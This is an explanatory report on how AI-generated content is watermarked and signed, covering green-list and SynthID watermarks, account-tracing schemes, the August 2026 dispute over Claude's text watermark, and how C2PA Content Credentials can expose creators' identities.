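# Privacy and Accountability in Tracing AI-Generated Content

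## How AI content is marked and what a check can reveal

Provenance is information about where content came from and how it has changed. Companies that run generative AI systems now attach this information to much of the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, largely because the law requires it. In the European Union, the duty to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026, and about 190 organisations have signed a Code of Practice on how to do it, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic's explanation of the hidden mark in text from its AI model Claude. The marks are meant to help people answer questions such as whether a photograph shows a real event or whether a student wrote an essay alone.

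*Provenance Without Surveillance*, a conference talk by three Meta employees (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), calls provenance "inherently dual-use" because data that shows where a picture came from can also reveal who made it, what device they used and how they work. How much it reveals depends on what the mark contains and who can read it.

### The parties

The user asks an AI system for content and may later publish it under a real name, a pseudonym or no name. The provider is the organisation that runs the system. It usually also holds the watermark key, the secret needed to read a hidden mark. A verifier is anyone who checks content for a mark, such as a teacher or a newsroom. Some verifiers run their own software, while others send the content to a detection service. An outside party has a piece of content and wants to know which person is behind it. This could be an employer looking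 for a leaker, a police force or somebody's former partner.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed law enforcement among the bodies eligible for its text detector, along with regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. A police force with that access is a verifier, but it may also want to identify the person who generated the content. This is why Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, sort observers by what they can access rather than by who employs them. Their "internal observer" can run the detector and holds the list that matches keys to accounts. Their "external observer" has neither and must rely on published content. They give the example of an authority that gets both the detector and the list for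 a single investigation. Unless someone revokes that access, the authority can keep tracing the same accounts until the keys change.

### Three places to keep provenance

Signed metadata is stored alongside the content, in the file's descriptive fields. The provider writes a short record, such as a statement that an AI system made the image, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the provider can produce but anyone can check. A forged or altered record fails the check. The EU Code calls for such a record, with a time stamp where the system has one. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, observes that the only existing technology that fits this description is C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Any C2PA-aware tool can read its signed records, called Content Credentials, without the provider's permission or help. But the record is easily lost,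 since a screenshot doesn't preserve it and a format conversion may not either. Free-form text has nowhere to store it, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, in the choice of words or the values of pixels, so it stays with a passage that somebody pastes into an email. Reading it requires the right key or software. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, lists ownership details, timestamps and unique IDs among the things a watermark may hold, but adds that it may only need to encode its own presence. Any message beyond presence is called the payload. A watermark without a payload is a zero-bit watermark, and a detector can only determine whether it is present. The EU Code exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking (a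 token is a word or a piece of a word), and the statistics further on make the reason fairly clear.

Provider records stay on the provider's own computers. The provider may keep its past outputs, condensed fingerprints of them, or a log of which account made which request, and a check compares the content with those records. The EU Code treats fingerprinting or logging as an optional extra. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking research, gives three reasons why records alone are not enough: they take a lot of storage and coordination between companies, they could expose private conversations with the model, and they cannot cover open-source models, which people run on their own machines. Records add nothing to the content, so a stranger who finds a text online learns nothing from them, but the company's request log normally links each request to an account.

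### Three questions about content

A check might answer whether AI was involved, which system was involved, or which account used it. People tend to run these together.

A keyed watermark can indicate both that AI was involved in a text and which company's model it was. Anthropic describes its own check as an estimate of how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. Another company's model would use a different key, so a positive result points to Claude specifically. A negative result is only weak evidence that no AI was involved, because the text may come from another company's model, be too short, or have been rewritten. Even running every provider's detector would not rule out AI, since some models don't mark their output. AI involvement can also be limited to the wording. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if every idea in it is the human author's, because Claude chose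 the words.

Account tracing links content to the user account that produced it. The link can come from an identifier in the payload, from a key that the provider reserves for one account, or from the logs. Identifying the person behind the account takes a payment record, an email address or something similar, which the provider may hold but a stranger usually does not. The research literature uses "attribution" for different things. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean naming the user. Zhao and colleagues use it to mean establishing that a given model produced an exact text, which matters when somebody wants to blame the company for that text.

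### Three things to learn about a person

The questions above concern content. An outside party is interested in people, and there are three rather different things to find out about them.

A check can reveal who wrote an anonymous post. It can also reveal that two items came from the same person or device, even without a name, a property called linkability. Linking lets an observer combine details from separate items. If one post mentions a town and another mentions an illness, knowing that they share an author greatly reduces the number of people who could have written them. If any linked item is signed, it identifies the author of all of them. Aremu and colleagues use "monitoring" for sustained linking, in which an observer follows one account through all of its known output.

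A watermark can reveal something about a person without any tracing, even if it carries no information about individuals. Suppose a student hands in an essay with their name on it, and the teacher runs a detector that finds a watermark. The teacher now has evidence that the student used AI, which may be private if the student was getting around a language difficulty and never told anyone. Reducing the watermark's payload would not prevent this, because the teacher got the name from the essay itself.

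### How a keyed text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list method, which is the simplest to follow. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random.

Software applies the watermark after the model scores the possible next tokens and before it draws one. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding token, or the preceding few, into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list. The software adds a small bonus to the score of each green token, and the model then draws as usual. The lists change at the next step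 because the preceding token has changed.

The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when many words would fit, but it has almost no effect when only one would. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whichever list the name is on. This keeps the text sensible, but it also makes highly predictable writing, such as much computer code or a passage the model has memorised, hard to mark.

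The detector needs the text and the key. It does not need the model or the user's prompt. For each token it rebuilds the lists from the key and the preceding words, looks up the colour, and counts the greens. A person writing without the key lands on green by luck, a share γ of the time. With T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the distance between the count and its expected value, measured in standard deviations.

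In a 200-token text with half of the vocabulary green, chance alone should give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or roughly 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the surplus of 30 is about 4.2 standard deviations, so z ≈ 4.2. A text written without the key would score that high roughly once in 90,000 tries by the usual bell-curve approximation, or about once in 75,000 by an exact count.

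Whether a text counts as marked depends on the chosen threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set it at z above 4, which a 200-token text passes with 129 or more green tokens, so the example's 130 is just enough. The false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked, is then about 3 in 100,000. This rate is a property of the threshold, not of any one text. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false accusations but more missed marked texts. At this setting, with a moderate bonus, the detector caught 98.4% of about 500 machine-written samples of 200 tokens. Those samples averaged nearly 160 green tokens, so the 130 in the example is a rather faint mark, which editing or predictable prose might explain.

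A detector's false-positive rate is easily confused with the chance that an accusation is wrong, which also depends on how many of the checked texts are marked. Suppose a testing company checks a million unmarked essays and 1,000 marked ones. Its detector correctly flags about 984 marked essays and wrongly flags about 30 unmarked ones, so about 3% of its accusations are false. With only 100 marked essays and the same million unmarked ones, it makes about 98 correct accusations and 30 false ones, so nearly a quarter are false.

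The arithmetic also assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment. Counting each distinct pair of context and token only once corrects for this. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *VOW*, using an exact test set to a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000. On a million unmarked texts, they got six false positives, where up to ten would be expected. The nominal rate can therefore hold in practice if the test accounts for repetition.

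Editing weakens the mark slowly. In a strict version of the scheme that forbids red tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way still leaves z at about 6.3. But Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme they tried.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that uses a kind of knockout tournament instead of the green list's bonus. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), the keys and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token a series of zeros and ones, and each round of the tournament favours candidates with a one. The detector averages these values over the text. The average is about one half for unmarked writing and higher for marked writing. As with the green list, the test checks whether the text scores higher than unmarked writing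 would, and the calculation includes nothing about the user unless the provider makes the key or the payload depend on who is asking.

### The case for limited checks

If a check can work without touching anyone's identity, perhaps systems should allow only that kind of check. The argument, which the rest of the subject largely turns on, goes like this:

1. Checking where content came from needs little information.
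2. Tracking people needs more.
3. A system can be built to release only the little that a check of origin needs.
4. Such a system therefore lowers the risk that provenance marks will help anyone track people.

Each step leans on something that may or may not be so.

A check of origin needs little information only if a yes or no is enough for the verifier's purpose. A yes or no carries at most one bit, whereas identifying one account out of a million takes about twenty bits. One bit may well be enough for an editor who wants to label a picture, but not for a fraud investigator who needs to find the account. When the content is text, it also has to be long enough for the yes or no to be reliable.

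Tracing a text to a user takes more text than detecting that a machine wrote it. Suppose a provider gives each of a million accounts its own green-list key, and someone tests a text against all of them. At a threshold of z = 4, about 30 innocent accounts will match by chance. To bring the risk of a false match across the whole search back down to 3 in 100,000, the tester has to raise the threshold to about 6.5. For writing that is 65% green, as in the example, this takes around 470 tokens, compared with about 180 for simple detection. Li and colleagues prove that, for watermarks that leave the model's output statistically unchanged, the text needed to name one user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. They also show that texts of certain lengths can be provably machine-made but impossible to trace.

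But logarithms grow slowly, so the protection in the example is only 290 extra tokens, and a page of writing has more than enough. Tracing also doesn't require a payload. Aremu and colleagues tested twelve zero-bit watermarks with up to 16 accounts, each with its own key. The key holder ran every account's detector on each output, picked the account with the highest score, and accepted it only if that score also passed the threshold for its key. This traced at least 96% of outputs to the right account. Whether people have different keys and how many keys an observer may test therefore matter at least as much as whether the mark carries a message. The claim also assumes that the observer knows nothing beforehand about who wrote the text. If only 16 people could have written a memo, four bits are enough to identify the author, and the student's essay needs none because its author is already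 known.

Parts of a system that releases only the answer about origin already exist. A provider can use one key for everybody, so that the watermark doesn't distinguish one account from another. The VOW protocol lets a verifier get a result without showing the text to the detection service, and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes detection keys that work only on content a policy allows. But the restriction would have to hold for all three carriers together, because a file with an anonymous watermark can still name the photographer in its metadata. Outsiders would also need some way to confirm that the restriction holds. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover information about a user, and a single shared key would fit that description. But as Desyatirikov points out, the company has not disclosed how many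 keys it uses or on what schedule, so outsiders cannot yet verify this.

The conclusion depends on what the system is compared with. A check that returns only yes or no looks safer than a watermark that reveals an account number to anyone with a detector, but it still gives the teacher a fact about the student that would be unavailable without a watermark. The conclusion also depends on how a determined tracker would operate. Limits on verifiers don't stop the provider from using its logs to trace its own users. But the logs stay with the company, while a watermark travels with the text, so limits on reading it would prevent tracking that logs alone don't make possible. How much tracking would actually happen by either method is unknown. Aremu and colleagues say they have shown a capability but have not observed anyone misusing it.

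## What a watermark can say about its user

A watermark can link a text to an account through the number it carries or the key used to produce it. A text from Claude could in principle be traced either way, which is why Anthropic's announcement of its watermark in August 2026 set off an argument about surveillance.

### From a yes or no to an account number

A payload is a binary number, so each extra bit doubles the number of users it can distinguish, and n bits can distinguish 2^n users. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 people, 20 bits for just over a million, and 33 bits for about 8.6 billion, which is more than the world's population.

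The number in a watermark need not contain a name or an address. It can be a string of digits that only someone with the provider's table can match to an account. But if every picture from an account carries the same number, an observer who can read the payloads can collect that account's pictures without the table. A provider could prevent this by encrypting the account number together with fresh random digits for each picture. The payloads would then look unrelated to everyone except the holder of the decryption key, who could still trace them all.

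Google's image watermark can carry enough data for either arrangement. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder network that adds a faint pattern to a finished picture and a decoder network that returns the payload and a score for whether the mark is present. One variant, SynthID-O, which Google offers to partner companies, holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, enough for four copies of a 33-bit number.

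Altering a watermarked picture can corrupt some of the watermark's bits. Gowal and colleagues tested 30 kinds of everyday alteration, such as cropping and compression. The decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly when the strength of the alteration varied at random, and 98.07% at the harshest settings. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would survive in about 57% of pictures at the first rate and only 7% at the second. Errors probably cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, so the true shares should be higher. The usual remedy is to use part of the payload for error correction. A BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, can fit a 64-bit number into 127 bits and repair any ten errors. At 98.07% accuracy, those 127 bits would contain two or three errors on average, so an account number would usually survive.

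Spare room in the watermark also protects innocent customers. Given an unmarked photograph, the decoder still returns 136 bits, but they are meaningless. If a provider has assigned a million 20-bit account numbers, about 95% of all possible numbers belong to someone, so a meaningless reading would nearly always match a real customer's number. If the provider scatters the same million accounts among 64-bit numbers, a random reading matches one about once in 18 trillion tries. SynthID-O's separate presence score adds another safeguard, though in the published tests one unmarked picture in a thousand still passed the threshold.

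Even a watermark that is read without error doesn't prove that the account holder made the picture. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the threats to their system, including attempts to attribute incriminating content to someone else. They train the encoder to tie each pattern to its picture, which makes a mark harder to copy onto another picture, but they consider perfect security impossible.

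None of this establishes what Google puts in the 136 bits. That figure is the capacity of the partner variant, and it would be the same if every picture carried an identical string of bits. Gowal and colleagues write that adapting the payload lets them serve different "generative models, users and deployment scenarios", so they clearly considered using it to tell users apart. They also say that when outside companies use the system as a service, payloads have to distinguish the customers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, likewise describes the payload as separating one deployment or customer from another. But a customer may be a whole company. OpenAI and ElevenLabs have both adopted SynthID, and a number that stands for OpenAI would cover all of its users.

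### A separate key for each account

A watermark can identify an account without a payload if each account has its own key, an approach Aremu and colleagues tested with 16 accounts. Using one key out of a million conveys about as much information as a 20-bit payload, at least to someone who can try all million keys.

Trying them all multiplies the errors. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for any one key, and the provider tests a text against a million account keys. The expected number of false matches is

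1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If one of the accounts produced the text, the search returns about eleven matches, ten of them wrong. If a person wrote the text without AI, the search still returns about ten matches, and the chance that it returns none is only about 1 in 22,000. Picking the highest score helps if one of the accounts produced the text and the text is long enough for that account to stand out. If a person wrote the text, the highest score belongs to a customer who matched by chance.

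A stricter threshold would prevent such false matches but require more text. A shortlist removes most of the need for that extra text, because someone with five suspects runs only five tests, and the risk of any false match at the original threshold is about 5 in 100,000. An employer who persuades the provider to test five employees might therefore be able to trace a text that is too short to trace by searching the whole customer base.

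If each user has a separate watermark key, the work of searching through the keys gives users little protection from a single investigation. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, rejected separate keys because even simple detection would mean trying every one, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. That would be too slow for a platform that wants to screen every post, but it is feasible for one text. A text of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 look-ups per key, or 90 billion for 180 million keys. If one processor core manages ten million look-ups a second, a hundred cores would finish in a minute and a half.

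### Multi-user watermarks

Cohen and colleagues wanted a watermark that could identify an account without this search. Their example is a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims won't think to check for a watermark, and if a dating site detects the bot and bans it, the scammer can move to another site. A watermark that traced the messages to the scammer's AI account would let the provider close that account or help the police find its owner. A yes-or-no watermark can't identify the account, so a provider that uses only that kind loses one way to hold the scammer responsible.

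The method encodes a user's account number with zero-bit watermarks. The provider creates two secret keys for each position in the number, one for 0 and one for 1, so a three-bit number needs six keys. To mark text for user 101, the software picks a position at random for each stretch of text. It marks the stretch with the "1" key for the first position, the "0" key for the second or the "1" key for the third. To read the number, the provider tests the text with all six keys and notes which key in each pair matches. A million users need 20 positions, which takes 40 keys instead of a million.

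One marked stretch is enough to show that the model was involved, because any of the keys will do. Naming the account takes a stretch for every position. Since the software chooses positions at random, some will come up repeatedly before others come up at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a number of L bits

L × (ln L + λ)

stretches are enough, except with a probability of at most e^(−λ). For 20 bits and a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, that is about 200 stretches. Each must be long enough for detection by itself. If that took 100 tokens, tracing would need some 20,000 tokens, or more than 50 pages, whereas separate account keys could manage with a few hundred tokens. The method saves computing time at a heavy cost in text.

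The stretches can come from more than one reply, however, so a scammer's whole message history might be enough where a single email would not. If the provider recovers only 15 of the 20 bits, that still narrows a million accounts to about 32, and a town or an employer mentioned in the text might identify the right one.

Users can also interfere with the reading of a watermark by mixing their outputs. Suppose accounts 0011 and 0101 each contribute to a document. Both numbers start with 0 and end with 1, so those bits are fixed, but the two users can set each middle bit to 0 or 1 by choosing whose passages to keep. They could produce 0111, which might be the number of someone who had no part in the document.

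Cryptographers address this with fingerprinting codes, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with a film studio sending advance copies to reviewers. Each copy has its own codeword, with one letter hidden in each of many scenes. Reviewers who want to leak the film can splice scenes from several copies, but each scene will still contain a letter that one of them received. The codewords are long and varied enough that the spliced version can be traced to at least one of the culprits and, except with negligible probability, to nobody else. The code can't guarantee identifying all of them, since they might leak one reviewer's copy unaltered.

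This protection requires a very long code. The basic code that Cohen and colleagues cite has length 100c² ln(n)λ, for n users of whom up to c collude. Here λ is a security parameter, and errors become rarer as it grows. With a million users and two colluders, the code is over 5,500 bits long before multiplying by λ, which is too long for a picture that carries 136 bits or for an essay. Cohen and colleagues also use a version that tolerates missing letters, and they say its constants are very large. The proof shows that tracing can in principle survive collusion, but it gives little reason to expect that a provider could determine who contributed what to a five-page report produced from three people's accounts.

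### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark on a help page in August 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reported on 11 August that the watermark would apply wherever Claude was available, although a European rule had prompted it. On the page, Anthropic promised an "imperceptible" watermark that would stay in text when it was copied, but didn't explain how it worked. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, recalls guessing that Anthropic would insert invisible characters.

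Slashdot quoted a Forbes report that described the reaction as a "firestorm on X". The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) collected some users' responses. One wrote "Stop the nonsense surveillance" and added that the EU doesn't get to decide for the whole world. Another objected, as a paying customer, to invisible marks in their own content and suggested moving to open-source models. A third couldn't see how the watermarks affected anyone except people who copy and paste straight from Claude.

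Anthropic replied on 14 August with a longer explanation. In its version of SynthID-Text, the secret key and the last few words determine choices that would otherwise be random, such as whether "overcast" or "grey" follows "The weather today was cold and". Anthropic compared this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The players notice no difference, but somebody who knows pi can work out from the record of moves where they came from.

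Nothing in that record identifies the players. But if a tournament organiser told each table to start from a different digit and wrote down which table had which, the same check would identify the table. Separate account keys would work the same way, and a reader couldn't tell from the text whether they had been used.

Anthropic denied that its watermark identifies users, and its statements together rule out both an account number in the payload and a separate key for each account. Its post says nobody could recover information about users, organisations or chats from the watermark or key. That alone might still allow a key for each account, because a random key contains nothing about the account holder if the link between them is stored in a separate table. But the summary at the top of the same post also says the watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", which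 would be false if Anthropic kept such a table.

Shared keys might still reveal smaller details. If Anthropic changed a shared key every month, a match would show roughly when Claude produced the text. If each model had its own key, a match would show which model produced it, which could greatly reduce the number of possible users if few people used that model. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't published its exact production settings, so it isn't clear whether it does either.

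Anthropic said of the watermark's worldwide use that it didn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and would keep looking at other approaches. Coverage has since widened, and by early December Anthropic listed models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 as carrying the text watermark, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The mark may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

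The paying customer objected to having a hidden mark in their own work without agreeing to it. Anthropic answered this complaint less directly, saying that watermarking adds no tokens, costs nothing extra and doesn't change who owns the output. All of that may be true, but it doesn't address the customer's lack of consent.

The original announcement had also worried people who use Claude only to tidy up their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) relayed a warning that proofreading alone might trigger the detector. The August explanation made this sound less likely, because the mark depends on words that Claude chooses and a light proofread may leave too few of them to detect. The same reasoning partly addresses the first user's complaint that Claude rewrites a whole file when asked to add one paragraph. If Claude copies the old paragraphs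 exactly, it makes almost no choices there and leaves little or no mark, but rephrasing them adds the mark along with the new wording.

Writers had a different objection, that watermarking could harm the prose. Gruber considered it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues in the text. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argued that "grey" and "overcast" aren't interchangeable to anyone who cares about writing. It also disputed Google's evidence that quality is unaffected. Google had compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from its Gemini models and found that the rates of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%. A thumbs-up from somebody who wanted a quick answer is a poor measure of prose, and a study with professional editors would be more convincing. But an unmarked model also chooses between such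 words at random, and 404 Media concedes that marked AI text may not be much worse than any other AI text. The mark's effect on style has no bearing on whether it identifies anyone.

### The "spymark" criticism

*Spymarks, not Watermarks*, an essay from September 2026, proposes the word "spymark" for a hidden signal that makes someone's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. It applies the word to SynthID, which it says can encode database identifiers that lead to a person's name, IP addresses, home address and political party.

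The essay correctly points out that 136 bits can hold a 64-bit identifier and leave 72 bits for error correction. An identifier can link to anything in the provider's database, so in principle a watermark could reveal everything on the list. In practice, that depends on what the provider has collected. A company that never recorded a customer's political party, for example, can't look it up.

The essay is wrong to infer what companies have done from what SynthID could carry. It says they have "built in robust tracking mechanisms", but its only evidence is the capacity figure and some demonstrations of its own. In one, a photograph carries the number 173 in subtle changes to its pixels. In another, eight word choices encode the same number in binary. The essay labels the records behind these numbers as fictional and says the text example isn't a SynthID decoder. The demonstrations make the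 idea easy to understand, but they contain no information about any picture or text from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

A few words can also hold much less information than the text example implies. If each word choice encodes one bit, swapping a single synonym changes the number, which may then point to another person. A durable text payload has to spread each bit over many words, which is why the method of Cohen and colleagues needs so much text. The 136-bit figure is for pictures and doesn't apply to Claude's prose. Even so, separate account keys are still a concern for text.

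The essay's best evidence is that, since the 1980s, some printers have added a pattern of tiny dots to their pages that encodes the date, the time and the printer's serial number. This precedent for hiding identifiers in ordinary products is a good reason to ask AI companies for more than assurances, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, are doing the same. Calling every hidden mark a spymark assumes that they are.

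### How to check that no identifier is present

A suspicious user can't examine Claude text and confirm that it contains no account number. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) pointed out in November that most people can't even test for the mark, because the labs tightly control detectors and keys. Wider access to detectors wouldn't solve the problem, because a detector that reports only whether the mark is present will give the same result whether or not the text also contains an identifier.

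Cohen and colleagues prove that when they build their user-tracing watermark from a suitable zero-bit scheme, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model's output from an unmarked model's, whatever prompts they use. A provider could therefore trace every user with a mark that outsiders could not feasibly detect. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to a particular kind of watermark, which no company is known to use. But it means that outsiders cannot examine a model's output and prove that it carries no identifier.

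Outsiders could still detect separate keys in some less careful designs. Anthropic says its calculation uses the key and the last few words. Suppose two users each ask Claude thousands of times to continue the same sentence, and count which word comes next. If both accounts share a key, and the system does nothing to vary the result between requests, both counts should favour the same words, perhaps with "grey" appearing more often than the model's ordinary odds would suggest. If the counts favoured different words, that would be evidence of separate keys, or of a key that changed between the two runs. Matching counts would only show that these two accounts shared a key at the time, since the provider could have given a third account its own.

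Such tests would be more useful if the provider published a specification: how many keys exist, what determines which one the system uses, how often they change, how long the payload is and what each part means. The provider could do this without revealing the keys themselves, which it has to protect from people who want to forge or remove marks. Google DeepMind has already released code for SynthID-Text, as Rijo reports, but the code doesn't show which keys another company's servers use for which customers. A specification could still be false, but the two-account test could refute a specific claim such as "one key for every customer, changed every three months". A claim of "no identifying information" is much harder to test from outside.

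An audit could go further, because the auditor could see the software and the keys. The auditor could check whether the part of the program that chooses words ever receives an account number, and count the keys in storage. The auditor could also test this directly by running the program twice with the same prompt, random seed and model, changing only the account. If the two texts differ in even one word, and repeated runs for a single account don't, something about the account is affecting the output. The auditor would also have to confirm that the program under review is the one running on the company's servers.

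The auditor could read the raw payloads in pictures from many accounts. If every picture has the same published string of bits, that payload can't distinguish between users. If the bits vary and look random, they might be encrypted account numbers or harmless serial numbers, and the auditor would need to see how the system produces them. Reading the known payload also wouldn't rule out a second watermark, so the auditor would have to inspect every step between the model and the finished file.

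Even a thorough audit covers only the system the auditor saw. A company could introduce account keys the following week, or assign one to a single customer if the authorities asked. Repeated surprise inspections would make this riskier for the company, and a permanent log of every change to the keys would give the next auditor a record to check.

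## What signed metadata discloses about people

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a watermark contains an account number, but anyone with the right software can read the signed metadata in a Content Credential. This helps users see what their files disclose, but it also helps anyone who wants to identify those users. Cameras and editing programs write Content Credentials too, so the metadata can expose people who have never used an AI system.

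### How a Content Credential works

When a reporter photographs a protest with a phone whose camera app supports the C2PA standard, the app first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Implementation guidance from C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, requires the app to state at least whether the file is new or an edit of something older. For a new picture, the app must also state the source, such as a camera or an AI model. It may add the time, the phone model and the location.

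The app then computes a hash of the picture, a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel does, and stores it with the assertions. If someone copied the assertions onto another photograph, the hash wouldn't match.

Next, the app lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single record, called the claim, and signs it with a private key. If an assertion were changed, it would no longer match its hash in the claim, and changing the claim would invalidate the signature.

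A stranger who checks the picture also has to know whose signature it is, so the app attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the signing key belongs to a particular app or device. The coalition keeps a list of authorities it trusts. Any organisation that runs an authority and meets the coalition's policy can join the list, according to a white paper from C2PA (2025). The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the app can put inside the file or on a server. If the reporter later crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor adds a second manifest to the first.

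A program validates the picture by recomputing the hashes, checking the signature, and looking for the certificate's authority on the trust list. It may find that the manifest is only well-formed, that it is also valid, or that it is fully trusted. The protest in the picture could still be staged, because even a full pass only means that the statements haven't changed since signing (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

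None of these steps requires the reporter's name. The app signs the file, and checking the file's origin requires confirming only that a genuine camera app signed it. Anything a credential discloses about a person comes from the optional statements or the certificate.

### Fields that can identify someone

The optional statements can be extensive. The list below draws mainly on *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group.

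| What a field can expose | Examples of fields | What somebody might work out |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Verified name, social media account, crypto wallet address | Who made the file, or which online profile is theirs |
| Place | GPS latitude, longitude and altitude; a 3D depth map of the scene | A home address, or the layout of a room |
| Time | Dates and times of capture and editing | Which shift an employee was working |
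| Device | Make and model of camera or lens; editing software | Which newsroom owns that equipment |
| Workflow | Crops, deletions, colour changes, use of AI | What an editor cut out, or how an artist works |

Metadata fields reveal more in combination. Millions of people can own the same phone model, but someone who used one to take a picture at a factory's loading bay at three in the morning probably works the night shift there.

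The label viewers see on a website usually summarises only a few of these fields. The World Privacy Forum points out that every program that handles the file is meant to have access to the complete record, except for anything redacted. A creator who looks only at the label may therefore underestimate what the file contains.

### Linking files that carry no name

A credential with no name, place or time can still identify its owner through its certificate. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that the standard supports only X.509 certificates, the type that secures websites, and that each has identifying features such as a serial number and a public key. If a camera signs 200 photographs with the same certificate, all 200 contain the same public key. If the photographer posts 199 of them anonymously and one under her own name, that key links her name to all 200.

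Even without a shared certificate, a file can be traced through the tool that signed it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026 by the video-focused human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a scenario in which a group that documents war crimes removes its name from footage shot in a conflict zone. The group uses the same software to publish under its own name in safer countries, so its public archive shows which tool it uses. A hostile government searches for that tool's signature, finds it on the anonymous footage, and asks which of the tool's users had people in the area.

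How much a signature reveals depends on how many people or organisations could have produced it. If 5,000 organisations use a tool but only three of them had staff in the region that month, the signature narrows the source to those three. If the tool were a popular phone's camera app, the signature would narrow the source only to everyone in the region who owned that phone.

WITNESS also describes a slower method, in which a state maps an activist photographer's movements by collecting manifests from months of their published work. This works even if no single file contains anything sensitive.

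### The core standard and the identity extension

Early versions of C2PA had assertions about "identified humans". According to the World Privacy Forum, the coalition removed them in version 2.0, in January 2024, to separate a file's technical history from its maker's identity. According to slides in IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), C2PA alone now covers hardware and software but not creators and publishers. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) says that the standard's own assertions can't include explicit personally identifiable information. But the record can still include GPS coordinates, and companies can define their own assertions.

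Names now enter a file's manifest through an extension developed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Its identity assertion can work through an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator, which collects and verifies evidence of who somebody is from social networks or companies that check identity documents. When that person exports a file, the aggregator issues a credential for that file containing the verified name or account, and the software adds the credential to the manifest. The aggregator could therefore record every time a customer signs a file, including files the customer never publishes.

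Many people want their names attached to what they make. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* argues that audiences need a way to confirm that content came from the person who claims it. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building AI Trust at Scale* gives the example of the singer FKA Twigs, who made an AI clone of herself to talk to fans. A verified identity would let fans tell her authorised clone from an imitation. Banning names from credentials would prevent this, but it is difficult to allow names without also identifying people who would rather stay anonymous.

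### The filmmaker's clip

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length another WITNESS scenario, about a documentary filmmaker. Her international distributors require C2PA, so she installs production software that supports it. On the setup screen, she fills in the fields for her name, email address and country.

By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened. For most of the year this does her no harm, since she wants credit for her film. Then she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers organising without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad without giving her name, but the file's metadata includes it.

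The press freedom organisation, and anyone it sends the original file to, can now read her name. If it posts the clip on a platform that strips metadata, the public may never see the name, but the organisation's own copy still contains it. Someone who breaks into its computers, or an employee who forwards the file to the wrong person, can expose her. The signature also makes her name harder to disown than one typed into a caption, because it ties her verified account to that exact recording.

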